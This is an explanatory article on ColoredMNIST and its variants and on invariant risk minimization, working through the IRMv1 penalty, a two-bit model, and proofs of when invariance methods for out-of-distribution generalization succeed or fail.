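### Digit first or label first

In the recipe, the digit determines the label Y, and the label determines the colour, each with some noise (digit → Y → colour). Causal graphs of the dataset often start with the label instead (digit ← Y → colour). Both processes can produce exactly the same data.

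One can also build the dataset label first, by tossing a fair coin for Y. The image is then picked at random from the half of the digits that matches Y with probability 0.75, and from the other half otherwise, and coloured as before. If MNIST had equal numbers of digits in each half, which is nearly true, red digits from 5 to 9 with label 1 would make up 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 30% of the first training environment under either procedure. Every other combination of digit, label and colour would also have the same share under both procedures, because P(digit) P(Y|digit) and P(Y) P(digit|Y) are the same joint distribution. In both graphs the digit and the colour are independent given the label, and the odds formula relies on this.

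The graphs make different predictions only about changes that ColoredMNIST does not include. Suppose a new environment had many more of the digits 5 to 9. If the digit comes first, a 7 still has label 1 with probability 0.75, and shape remains a stable feature. If the label comes first, the extra high digits could come from a change in P(Y). For example, if 90% of images had label 1, a 7 would have label 1 with probability 0.964. Shape would then no longer be a stable feature, because its relation to the label would vary between environments.

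In a dialogue between two invented students, Eric and Irma, Arjovsky and colleagues discuss whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Irma reports the view that MNIST's pixels are an effect of the label, because the writer had a digit in mind before drawing it. Eric replies that in most image datasets people look at a picture and then label it, so the label is an effect of the picture. If they label it almost without error, P(Y|X) is likely to be stable. Irma gives the counterexample of an X-ray labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient, where nobody derives the label from the image.

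The colour comes after the label, whether the digit or the label comes first, and it carries information about the label's errors. This pattern cannot arise when a person labels finished photographs, but it can when technicians use a darker stain on samples they already know to be cancerous.

### Other datasets with the same name

Many papers that report results on "ColoredMNIST" use a modified version of the original dataset. The versions differ in flip rates, number of labels and sometimes noise, so scores on different versions are often not comparable.

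*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) includes a version of ColoredMNIST in DomainBed, its test suite of seven image datasets. This version uses all 70,000 MNIST images, coloured red or blue and divided among three environments so that no image appears in two. The paper's results use flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, although its description of the dataset gives 0.3 as the middle value. Each environment is used in turn for testing, and the other two for training.

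Only the split that tests on rate 0.9 repeats the original problem. When the test environment has rate 0.1, the training rates are 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.55, so colour is almost useless on the pooled data and the best pooled rule is the shape rule. The same is true when the test rate is 0.2, because 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.5. A model that learns the best pooled rule would score 75%, 75% and 10% on the three splits. This averages 53%, close to the 52% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM. An average near 50% on this version therefore usually means that the model succeeded on two splits and failed completely on the third, not that it was guessing.

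Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that ColoredMNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the environment influences the true relation between image and label. In the other six, they expect the environment to change mainly the distribution of images. They also rule out methods that exploit knowledge of how a synthetic dataset was made. For example, turning every image grey would remove the colour problem, but it would not test how a method handles a spurious feature that nobody has identified.

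In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) introduce a harder version, Extended ColoredMNIST, because the original's solution is too easy to characterize. Digit shapes have the same distribution in every environment of the original, so a method can find the solution by keeping only features whose distribution doesn't change. The extended version adds a blue channel, which is on in a fraction of images that varies between environments. In their experiments, the label noise is 25% when blue is off and 75% when it is on, so a 7 usually has label 1 without blue and label 0 with it.

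Blue alone does not help predict the label, but it is needed to interpret the digit. A predictor that uses both is right 75% of the time in every environment, while one that uses only the digit can fall to 25%. A method that discards every feature whose frequency varies between environments would discard blue and fail. The red and green channels follow the noisy label, as in the original ColoredMNIST. "Extended ColoredMNIST" also refers to a separate collection of tasks in which each label has its own colour.

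*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) adds rotation to ColoredMNIST and keeps the 25% label noise. Each environment has a rotation angle, in steps of 45 degrees, and a colour flip rate, in steps of 0.1. The paper uses between 3 and 17 training environments, with the total number of examples fixed, to study the effect of more varied training data. The test images are upright and have a flip rate of 0.5, so colour is uninformative at test time, whereas in the original test set its correlation with the label is reversed. P(Y|X) still changes between training and test, because a 7 in the test set has the same label probabilities in either colour.

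ERM is less likely to rely on colour in this version, called Rotated-Colored MNIST, than in the original. If the nine other flip rates from 0 to 0.9 are equally common in training, colour matches the label on only 56% of the pooled images, and shape is already the better predictor. Adding environments can therefore help a model both by showing that the relation between colour and label varies and by weakening that relation in the pooled data.

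Researchers who study how to remove bias from models often use a version with ten labels, one for each digit, and ten colours. Each digit has its own colour in nearly all the training images and other colours in the test images. If the labels have no noise, the image determines the label and P(Y|X) never changes. Models can still fail on these datasets, as in the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues, because the shortcut has too few exceptions. If the colour matches the digit 99% of the time, only 600 of the 60,000 training images are exceptions.

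In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) use a single training set with a 99% correlation and describe the problem as one of imbalanced groups. They test separately on images with the usual colour and the opposite colour. They found that the strongest patterns of variation across the training images correspond to colour, while weaker ones carry the information about shape. This may help explain why networks learn colour first, and it does not depend on whether P(Y|X) changes. But with only one training environment, a method has no variation between environments from which to learn that colour is spurious.

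Studies also differ in the data a method may use. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) includes Colored MNIST in a setting where the model also receives unlabeled images from the test environment. In the original recipe, such images would reveal the reversal. Shape and colour agree on a share 0.75 − p/2 of the images, where p is the flip rate, so a share of 30% implies a flip rate of 0.9. Given that shape is right 75% of the time, a method could work this out, reverse its use of colour and score 90%. The 75% ceiling therefore does not apply to methods that adapt to the test environment.

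The table lists which versions contain concept shift. It includes the noise-free version from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, in which selection creates the correlation.

| Version | Label noise | Colour flip rate in training | Colour flip rate in test | Concept shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| DomainBed | 25% | Two of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 | The third | Yes |
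| Extended, with a blue channel | 25% or 75%, depending on blue | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| Rotated-Colored | 25% | 3 to 17 environments, various rates | 0.5 | Yes |
| Noise-free, built by selection | None | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.9 | No |
| Ten labels and ten colours, noise-free | None | Usually low | Higher | No |
| One training set at 99%, if noise-free | None | 0.01 | Each group tested separately | No |

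## How invariant risk minimization rejects the colour

Comparing the two training environments of ColoredMNIST shows which feature is unstable, because only the colour's accuracy in predicting the label differs between them. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this comparison into a training objective, invariant risk minimization (IRM), and made ColoredMNIST to test it.

### From subsets of variables to learned features

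The idea comes from causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) look for the direct causes of Y among a set of measured variables. They use the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables other than Y. Their method tests, for every subset of the measured variables, whether Y has the same relation to that subset in every environment. It then returns the variables that all the passing subsets share. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the result contains only direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so even the empty subset passes and the method returns no variables.

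One of their examples uses data on gene activity, some of it from experiments that knocked out other genes. One gene's activity varied more in the knockout experiments than in the ordinary data, so the empty subset failed the test. Once they took a second gene's activity into account, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that second gene passed.

The method does not work on images. It has to test every subset of the input variables, and the images that Arjovsky and colleagues used consist of 392 numbers (14 × 14 for each of the two colour channels), which gives 2³⁹² subsets. Even with unlimited computing time, no subset would separate shape from colour. Pixels from the red channel alone show red digits and are blank for green ones, so any set of pixels that shows the digit also reveals its colour.

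Adding the two channels removes the colour, but the sum is a function of the pixels, not a subset of them. Koyama and Yamaguchi describe choosing a subset as multiplying each input coordinate by 0 or 1. They generalize this to any function h(X) and require that P(Y|h(X)) be the same in every environment.

IRM also requires less to stay the same across environments. Peters and colleagues require the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment. In the earlier example with the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, the noise variance is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, so their test would reject X₁ even though it is the only cause of Y. IRM compares only the average of Y given X₁, which is X₁ in both environments.

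### One classifier that is optimal everywhere

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing w∘Φ for the two applied in sequence, the problem is:

minimize over Φ and w the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the training environments,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

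IRM requires w to be the best classifier in each environment separately, whereas ERM requires it to be the best only for the pooled data. If Φ passes on the colour, no w can meet IRM's requirement, because the best classifier gives colour more weight in the environment where colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time than in the one where it does so 80% of the time. If Φ passes on only the shape, the same classifier is best in both environments.

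With squared loss, the best single prediction for all inputs with Φ(X)=z is their average label, E[Y|Φ(X)=z]. One classifier can therefore be best in every environment, as the constraint requires, exactly when these averages agree for every z that the environments share. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also prove this for logistic loss in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. The best output is then the logarithm of the odds of the label, which again depends only on the average.

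With two labels, the average label determines the probability of each. The constraint therefore requires P(Y|Φ(X)) to be the same in every training environment, so IRM searches for a representation under which the concept shift disappears. A Φ that maps every input to the same value satisfies the constraint whenever the labels have the same proportions in every environment, which is why IRM also minimizes risk.

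An invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case risk. Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that it does if, for every environment it might face, it might also face a modified one in which the invariant feature contains all the input's information about the label. In their example, a dog photographed on grass could also be photographed in a studio, with the same light and wind but a plain screen behind it. The equivalent in ColoredMNIST is an environment with a colour flip rate of 0.5, where the digits are unchanged but their colour gives no information about the label. If such an environment is possible, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the best one that uses shape alone.

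### The two-bit model

To see what IRM selects, Kamath and colleagues reduce ColoredMNIST to two bits. The label Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for the shape and equals Y with probability 0.75. X₂ stands for the colour and equals Y with probability 1 − p, where p is the colour flip rate. The prediction f can be any number, with its sign giving the guess and its size the confidence. The loss is half the squared error, ½(f − Y)². The model leaves out the difficulty of recognizing a digit, so it shows which predictor each objective selects when all predictors are equally easy to learn.

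With four possible inputs, a representation is simply a way of grouping them, since inputs in the same group must receive the same prediction. There are 15 ways to group four inputs. Kamath and colleagues calculate the average label for every possible group and find only three groupings whose averages do not depend on p:

- All four inputs together. The average label is 0.
- Inputs where shape and colour agree, and inputs where they disagree. The average label is 0 in both groups.
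- Inputs grouped by shape. The averages are 0.5 and −0.5.

So only two predictors satisfy the constraint, one that always predicts 0 and one that predicts 0.5·X₁. The first has a risk of 0.5 in each environment and the second has a risk of 0.375. IRM therefore chooses the shape predictor. ERM, trained on the same two environments, ends up with quite different predictions:

| Input | ERM prediction | IRM prediction |
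|---|---|---|
| Digit from 5 to 9, red (X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1) | 0.8889 | 0.5 |
| Digit from 5 to 9, green (X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1) | −0.3077 | 0.5 |
| Digit from 0 to 4, red (X₁ = −1, X₂ = 1) | 0.3077 | −0.5 |
| Digit from 0 to 4, green (X₁ = −1, X₂ = −1) | −0.8889 | −0.5 |

The ERM column shows the pooled label probabilities from the previous section, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so the 0.944 for a red 7 becomes 0.889. The colour always determines the sign of the ERM prediction.

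ERM has a lower risk than IRM in both training environments. Its risk is 0.17 where p = 0.1 and 0.27 where p = 0.2, while IRM's is 0.375 in both. In the test environment, where p = 0.9, IRM's risk is still 0.375, but the ERM predictor has a risk of 0.985 and misclassifies 90% of the inputs. It does worse there than a predictor that ignores the input and always predicts 0, which would have a risk of 0.5.

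### From the constraint to the IRMv1 penalty

A neural network can learn too many representations to list, and the IRM problem is hard to solve directly because each constraint contains an optimization problem. Whenever Φ changes, the best classifier in each environment changes too. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive IRMv1, an approximation that they can optimize with ordinary gradient descent.

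*Invariant Risk Minimization* first replaces the constraint that w be optimal in every environment with a penalty for how far w is from optimal in each one. A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the risk.

The squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment is an obvious penalty, but it can lead gradient descent away from the invariant solution. In the example with X₁ → Y → X₂, suppose that Φ outputs the pair (X₁, c·X₂) and that w puts weight 1 on the first number and 0 on the second. The invariant solution is c = 0. In the environment with variance 10, the squared distance is 1.65 at c = 1 and 83 at c = 0.1, but 0 at c = 0. As c shrinks, the best classifier puts an ever larger weight on c·X₂ to compensate, so the distance grows and gradient descent would move c away from 0.

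Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this problem by using the equations that the best linear classifier must satisfy under squared loss, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. Their penalty is the squared difference between the two sides. In the same example, it equals 100c², which falls smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

Training could still drive the new penalty towards zero without making the predictor any more invariant. For example, multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the penalty by 10,000. Fixing w and training only Φ prevents this, and loses nothing because any change to w can be made in Φ instead. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that w can be the single number 1. Φ then outputs the prediction, and w is only a "dummy" classifier that multiplies it by 1.

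With w fixed at 1, the penalty is the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w, and in this form it can be used with other losses as well. The result is IRMv1:

minimize over Φ the sum, over the training environments, of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The derivative shows whether scaling all of the model's outputs up or down by a common factor would reduce the risk in that environment. If it would, the penalty is positive.

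### The penalty on shape and on colour

In the two-bit model, the derivative is the average of (f − Y)·f. For a shape predictor f = a·X₁, this is a² − 0.5a, because X₁² is always 1 and the average of X₁Y is 0.5. The derivative is zero at a = 0.5 in both environments, so the penalty for that predictor is also zero.

For a colour predictor b·X₂, the derivative is b² − 0.8b in the environment with p = 0.1 and b² − 0.6b in the one with p = 0.2. The first is zero at b = 0 and b = 0.8, and the second at b = 0 and b = 0.6, so only b = 0 makes both zero. At the compromise b = 0.7, the derivatives are −0.07 and 0.07, because b is too small for the first environment and too large for the second. The squared derivatives sum to a penalty of 0.0098.

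The colour predictor's penalty is only 0.0098, and its risk summed over the two environments is 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape predictor. For the shape predictor to beat this colour predictor, the weighted penalty must exceed the 0.24 difference in risk, so λ must be greater than 0.24/0.0098, or about 24.

In practice 24 is not enough, because a model can mix the two features. The ERM predictor is 0.29·X₁ + 0.60·X₂, with a summed risk of 0.44 and a penalty of only 0.0036. The shape predictor does not beat it until λ is about 87, and by then other mixtures score better than either. For any mixture a·X₁ + b·X₂, the derivative is

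a² + b² − 0.5a − r·b·(1 − a)

where r is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. For it to be zero in both, b·(1 − a) must be zero. Setting a = 1 would then require b² = −0.5, which is impossible, so b must be 0 and a must be 0 or 0.5. An infinite penalty weight would therefore leave the same two predictors as the full IRM constraint. This depends on the label noise being 25%; with less than about 15%, some mixtures also escape the penalty, and IRMv1 can then fail.

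With a finite weight, some colour remains. The table shows the mixture that minimizes the IRMv1 objective for several values of λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Risk in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

The weight on shape overtakes the weight on colour when λ is about 40. Above that value, the sign of the prediction always follows the shape, and test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75%. The colour still affects the confidence, so the test risk keeps falling after the accuracy has stopped changing. The weight on colour never reaches zero, because a small weight reduces the training risk in proportion to its size but adds to the penalty only in proportion to its square.

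Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, reach a similar conclusion using mathematics from the physics of phase transitions. They classify training objectives by how each affects a shortcut that the model relies on only slightly. Some objectives remove the shortcut completely once the penalty weight passes a threshold, whereas IRMv1 mostly shrinks it and leaves some reliance on it at any finite penalty weight. In their experiments with small networks, reliance on the shortcut did not always fall steadily as they raised IRMv1's penalty weight.

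This helps explain why people use such large weights. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues searched over training settings in which λ was 1 for the first 50 to 250 of 501 steps and then jumped to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. Raising λ late probably stops the penalty from keeping the model near the predictor that always outputs 0, which has no penalty. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which uses IRMv1 as a baseline for work on language models, also raises the weight from 1 during training.

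When the penalty is computed from samples, squaring a noisy estimate of the derivative gives a result that is too large on average, even when the true derivative is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by estimating the derivative on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the results. The errors are independent, so the product of the estimates equals the true square on average.

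A larger penalty weight is not always better on real data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested IRM with penalty weights from 10 to 100 on a text classification task in which actors' names were a shortcut.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports that as the weight rose, a measure of the model's sensitivity to the names fell from 0.146 to 0.049, but accuracy on the shifted test data also fell, from 74.5% to 70.4%. At the highest weight, the names still influenced the model's output on positive examples, but in the opposite direction.

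### Worst-case training and distribution matching

Other methods also use the division into environments, but they compare different things, so they can keep the colour or discard the shape.

Worst-case training minimizes the highest risk across the training environments. In the two-bit model, the highest risk is in the environment with p = 0.2, where colour is less reliable, so training produces the best predictor for that environment alone, about 0.35·X₁ + 0.49·X₂. Its risk is 0.26 there and 0.18 in the other training environment, both well below the shape predictor's 0.375. But its sign still follows the colour, and its risk in the test environment is 0.83.

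Some versions subtract a baseline from each environment's risk so that a noisy environment does not dominate. This doesn't help here because, as Arjovsky and colleagues showed, the solution still minimizes some weighted average of the training risks. A weighted mixture of the two environments is equivalent to a single environment with a flip rate between 0.1 and 0.2, and throughout that range colour predicts the label better than shape does. Worst-case training protects against mixtures of the training environments, but the test environment is far outside them. Wang and colleagues likewise found that GroupDRO, a common form of worst-case training, reduced a shortcut's influence at first, but the influence then levelled off above zero.

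Distribution matching instead looks for features that are equally common in every environment. It comes from domain adaptation, where a model is trained on labeled data from one environment and unlabeled data from the environment where it will be used. The table applies this criterion and two others to the ColoredMNIST training environments, with labels coded as −1 and +1.

| Compared between environments | Colour, p = 0.2 and p = 0.1 | Shape, p = 0.2 and p = 0.1 |
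|---|---|---|
| Share of all images that are red, or show a digit from 5 to 9 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| The same share among images with label 1 | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% |
| Average label of those red images, or of those digits | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Plain distribution matching compares the first row across environments. In each environment, half the images are red, so colour passes this test. Shape also passes, but the combination of the two fails, because shape and colour agree on 65% of images in one environment and 70% in the other. A method that must choose between colour and shape by training error will choose colour.

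Matching distributions can also reject a stable feature. In the example with X₁ → Y → X₂, the variance of X₁ differs between the environments, so a method that matches distributions would not keep X₁ as it is. Matching can also reduce accuracy when the proportions of the labels change. Arjovsky and colleagues give a case where half the labels are 1 in the first environment and 90% are 1 in the second. If a classifier's features match across the environments and it predicts each label half the time in the first, it must do the same in the second. It can then be right on at most 60% of the examples in the second (the paper gives the limit as 20%, which is too low), even if a model trained only on the first environment would have done well there.

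Matching within each class, the second row of the table, compares features only among examples with the same label. It rejects colour and keeps shape, so it could in principle solve ColoredMNIST too. When the labels have the same proportions in every environment, it is a stricter requirement than keeping P(Y|Φ(X)) the same. If P(Φ(X)|Y) and P(Y) are both the same everywhere, then by Bayes' rule P(Y|Φ(X)) must be too.

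That strictness becomes a weakness when the mix of digits varies between environments. Suppose the digits 5 to 9 made up 70% of the images in one training environment instead of half, and the label noise stayed at 25%. A 7 would still have label 1 with probability 0.75, so the shape rule would be as good as before and IRM could keep it. But among images with label 1, the share showing a digit from 5 to 9 would rise from 75% to 87.5%, so matching within classes would reject shape along with colour. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this usually happens when only the frequencies of the inputs change. They show that, for inputs with finitely many values and noisy binary labels, almost any such change makes matching within classes reject every informative representation, even though P(Y|X) is the same in every environment and the whole input would be safe to use.

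## Proofs of when invariance methods succeed and fail

In the two-bit model, one can list every predictor and check that IRM picks the one based on shape. Listing every predictor is impossible in a real learning problem, so a guarantee has to come from assumptions about how the data arose and how many environments there are.

### The guarantee for linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models. They assume that some hidden stable variables Z₁ determine the label up to noise:

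Y = g·Z₁ + ε, where ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁

The input X is a linear mixture of Z₁ and other hidden variables Z₂, and some linear map recovers Z₁ from X. Z₂ can be correlated with both Z₁ and ε, and these correlations can differ between environments. The earlier example X₁ → Y → X₂ fits this description, even when only mixtures of X₁ and X₂ are observed.

Suppose the input has d coordinates and the representation is linear with rank r, so it passes on r independent numbers. If there are at least d − r + d/r training environments, and they differ enough from each other, then any predictor that uses such a representation and is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. Roughly, the environments differ enough if each adds a constraint that the others don't imply. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this condition fails only in exceptional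 cases.

The formula often gives far more environments than necessary. For the example with X₁ and X₂, d is 2 and r is 1, so it gives three environments, but two are enough. For a predictor a·X₁ + b·X₂, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b², which can be zero at two different values of σ² only if b is zero. For a linear model on ColoredMNIST's 392 pixel values, the formula gives 783 environments at rank 1 and 198 at rank 196. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic. They simulated linear data with ten stable and ten spurious coordinates, for which the formula gives 12 environments if the representation keeps all the stable ones. With only three environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, usually by orders of magnitude.

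The theorem does not cover ColoredMNIST, which has only two training environments and in which a digit's shape is not a linear function of its pixels. Kamath and colleagues point out that the label noise also violates the theorem's assumptions. In the two-bit model, the noise ε is the label minus its average given the shape, which is 0.5·X₁. So ε is either 0.5 or −1.5 when X₁ is 1, and either −0.5 or 1.5 when X₁ is −1. Its mean is zero in both cases, but it isn't independent of the shape. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the theorem to nonlinear models but could not prove that environments are usually different enough.

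Kamath and colleagues prove a narrower result that does cover the two-bit model. Any two different colour flip rates are enough to determine which predictors are invariant at every flip rate. For IRMv1, this is because the derivative in the penalty is linear in the flip rate, so if it is zero at two rates it is zero at all of them. They also prove a more general version for the full IRM constraint. If there are finitely many inputs and labels, and their probabilities are analytic functions of some parameter (smooth enough that their values on a short interval determine the rest), then almost any two environments suffice. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities could change in a new way outside the range seen in training.

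Two environments can be enough for ColoredMNIST, but this has been proved only for a learner that has unlimited data and already reads the digits perfectly.

### A penalty of zero for a predictor that uses colour

IRMv1 can fail even in the two-bit model. Kamath and colleagues lowered the label noise to 10% and set the colour flip rates in training to 0.2 and 0.25. They compared ERM, the full IRM constraint and the linear form of IRM, which is IRMv1 with an infinite penalty weight. The predictions below are for a digit whose shape suggests label 1, and the losses are half the mean squared error.

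| | Prediction if colour agrees with shape | Prediction if it disagrees | Loss, p = 0.2 | Loss, p = 0.25 | Test loss, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear form relies on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is about twice that of full IRM, because the IRMv1 penalty only measures whether scaling all the outputs by one common factor would help. In the first environment, the true average label is 0.946 when colour and shape agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The linear form's predictions are slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second. Scaling both up would improve one and worsen the other by the same amount, so the derivative is zero. The same cancellation happens in the second environment. Adjusting the two outputs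 separately would improve the predictions in both environments, so this predictor violates the full constraint.

The algebra also shows when the problem arises. Let m be 1 minus twice the label noise, and r be 1 minus twice the colour flip rate. For a mixture a·X₁ + b·X₂, the derivative is

a² + b² − m·a − r·b·(1 − 2m·a)

The IRMv1 penalty is zero at every flip rate if b = 0 and a is either m (the shape predictor) or 0, as intended. It is also zero if a = 1/(2m) and b² = 1/2 − 1/(4m²), but this solution exists only when the label noise is below 14.6% or above 85.4%. With 10% noise, it puts a weight of 0.33 on colour, compared with 0.25 for ERM. ColoredMNIST's 25% noise rules it out. These cutoffs are for squared loss. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure for logistic loss with 5% noise. At 25% noise, the only solutions to the corresponding equations that treat the two labels symmetrically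 are again the shape predictor and zero.

Kamath and colleagues show that adding environments doesn't change which predictor the linear form selects, as long as all the flip rates are below 0.28. It would select the shape predictor only if the average flip rate were between 0.29 and 0.71, where colour predicts the label much less well anyway. Raising the penalty weight gives a worse predictor here, because it moves the solution from ERM's towards the linear form's.

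This failure affects only confidence, however. All three predictors in the table give the label that the shape suggests, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not reveal the failure.

Kamath and colleagues give another example, in which even full IRM selects a poor predictor. Two features each yield an invariant predictor. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, whose loss elsewhere can approach 0.50, no better than always predicting 0. This problem does not arise in ColoredMNIST because its only informative invariant predictor uses shape and has the same loss in every environment.

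Sampling error is a more practical worry. With exactly 25% label noise and flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the linear form learns the shape predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed each of these rates by at most half a percentage point, about what one might see in a finite sample, the only solution left was to predict 0 for every input. The change barely affected IRMv1 with a moderate penalty weight, but with a large enough weight it also predicted 0 for every input. The weight therefore has to grow with the amount of data, but not too fast.

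ColoredMNIST is less fragile than this because two environments impose fewer conditions than three. If the label noise were 24.5% in the environment with p = 0.1 and 25.5% in the one with p = 0.2, the mixture 0.41·X₁ − 0.08·X₂ would still have a penalty of exactly zero, and its predictions would follow the shape.

### More spurious features than environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs when there are several spurious features, as there can be in the background of a photograph. In the paper's model, the label is drawn first. The stable features are then Gaussian, centered on one point for label 1 and on the opposite point for label −1, and these points are the same in every environment. The spurious features are generated the same way, except that their centers and spread depend on the environment.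 The input combines both sets of features without losing information, and the learner has unlimited data.

If that function is linear, IRM's success depends on the number of environments. When there are more environments than spurious dimensions, IRM finds the best predictor based on the stable features alone. Otherwise, it relies on spurious features.

To see why, suppose two spurious features have variance 1, and their averages for label 1 are (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum averages 3 in both environments, with the same variance. One classifier based on the sum is therefore optimal in both and is right about 98% of the time. In a new environment where the averages are (−2, −1), it is wrong about 98% of the time. Finding such a combination means solving one equation per environment with one unknown per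 spurious dimension, which is generally possible until the environments outnumber the dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a predictor built only from spurious features can have a lower training risk than the best stable one, so IRM would prefer it.

ColoredMNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, so it meets this condition, although its features are not Gaussian. Photographs from four countries, with dozens of varying background features, would not meet it.

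Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for nonlinear models. They construct a predictor that nearly matches the best invariant one on the training data and nearly minimizes the IRMv1 objective, yet behaves like ERM on almost every input from an environment whose spurious features are centered far enough away. If the new environment reverses the correlations, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The construction works because high-dimensional Gaussian data concentrate in small regions. A flexible enough model can use the stable features inside the regions containing the training data and the spurious ones everywhere else. The penalty is computed only on training data, so the model's behavior elsewhere hardly affects it. They extend this argument to several alternatives to IRM and conclude that, in this setting, none of them fundamentally improves on ERM.

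That conclusion requires test inputs from regions where training inputs almost never fall, and ColoredMNIST has no such regions. Red 7s and green 7s both appear in training, and the test set only changes their proportions. A predictor that ignored colour on nearly all training images, including those with the less common colour, would have to ignore it on the test images too. The theorem also shows only that a bad solution exists, not whether gradient descent finds it.

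### Representations that do not overlap

The IRM constraint compares the average label between environments only at representation values that occur in both. If the environments share no values, the constraint holds automatically. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset to exploit this. It has what they call "strong triangle spuriousness", meaning that colour, label and environment are all more strongly linked to each other than shape is to the label.

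Their dataset, CMNIST+, uses three colours and keeps the 25% label noise. In the first training environment 90% of images have label 1, and in the second 10% do. Images with label 1 are mostly green in the first environment and mostly blue in the second, while images with label 0 are mostly red in both. A parameter ρ sets how often an image has the usual colour for its label and environment. When ρ is high, a green image almost certainly comes from the first environment, where most images have label 1. A network can therefore infer the environment from the colour and predict that environment's most common label. The constraint does little to prevent this, because it compares the environments only at feature values they share, and they share few. In the test environment the labels are balanced and most images with label 1 are red.

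IRM's test accuracy fell from 58% at ρ = 0.8 to 49% at ρ = 0.9. At the same two values, ERM scored 30% and 25%, and a model trained on grey images scored 73% and 74%. Guo and colleagues added a penalty to IRM that matches the features of same-label images across environments, which forces the representations to overlap. The penalty raised IRM's accuracy at ρ = 0.8 to 67% or 70%, depending on how they measured the mismatch, but made no difference at ρ = 0.9. Matching without IRM scored 30% or less.

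Guo and colleagues describe the relation between shape and label as invariant, but their construction makes it vary between environments. If each digit had its expected label 75% of the time, no environment could have more than 75% of its images with label 1. Reaching 90% requires picking images by label, and then a digit whose shape suggests label 1 has that label with probability 0.96 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Shape is therefore also unstable by the IRM criterion, and IRM may discard it for a reason unrelated to overlap. They also balanced the labels within each environment, which restores the 75%, and IRM's accuracy still fell sharply as ρ increased. Overlap is therefore probably part of the explanation, but the accuracies above don't isolate its effect.

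This escape isn't possible on ColoredMNIST, because its two training environments are so alike that the best possible guess at an image's environment is right only 52.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues give the same explanation for IRM's success on the original dataset, and they found that IRM's accuracy fell gradually as they moved the training data from ColoredMNIST towards CMNIST+.

### How much data, and how much computing

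Most of these proofs assume unlimited data and ignore how much computation the search takes. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) addresses both limitations.

They first prove that finding the stable feature can be computationally infeasible even when the data are sufficient to identify it. The proof starts from a problem in which the label depends on a long list of inputs only through one hidden combination of a few of them. Trying every combination would find the right one with a reasonable amount of data, but they assume that no fast algorithm can. They then give each example one extra, spurious input, equal to the label times a factor that differs between environments, plus noise. Any fast method that recovered the stable feature from these data would also solve the original problem. The construction needs only two environments.

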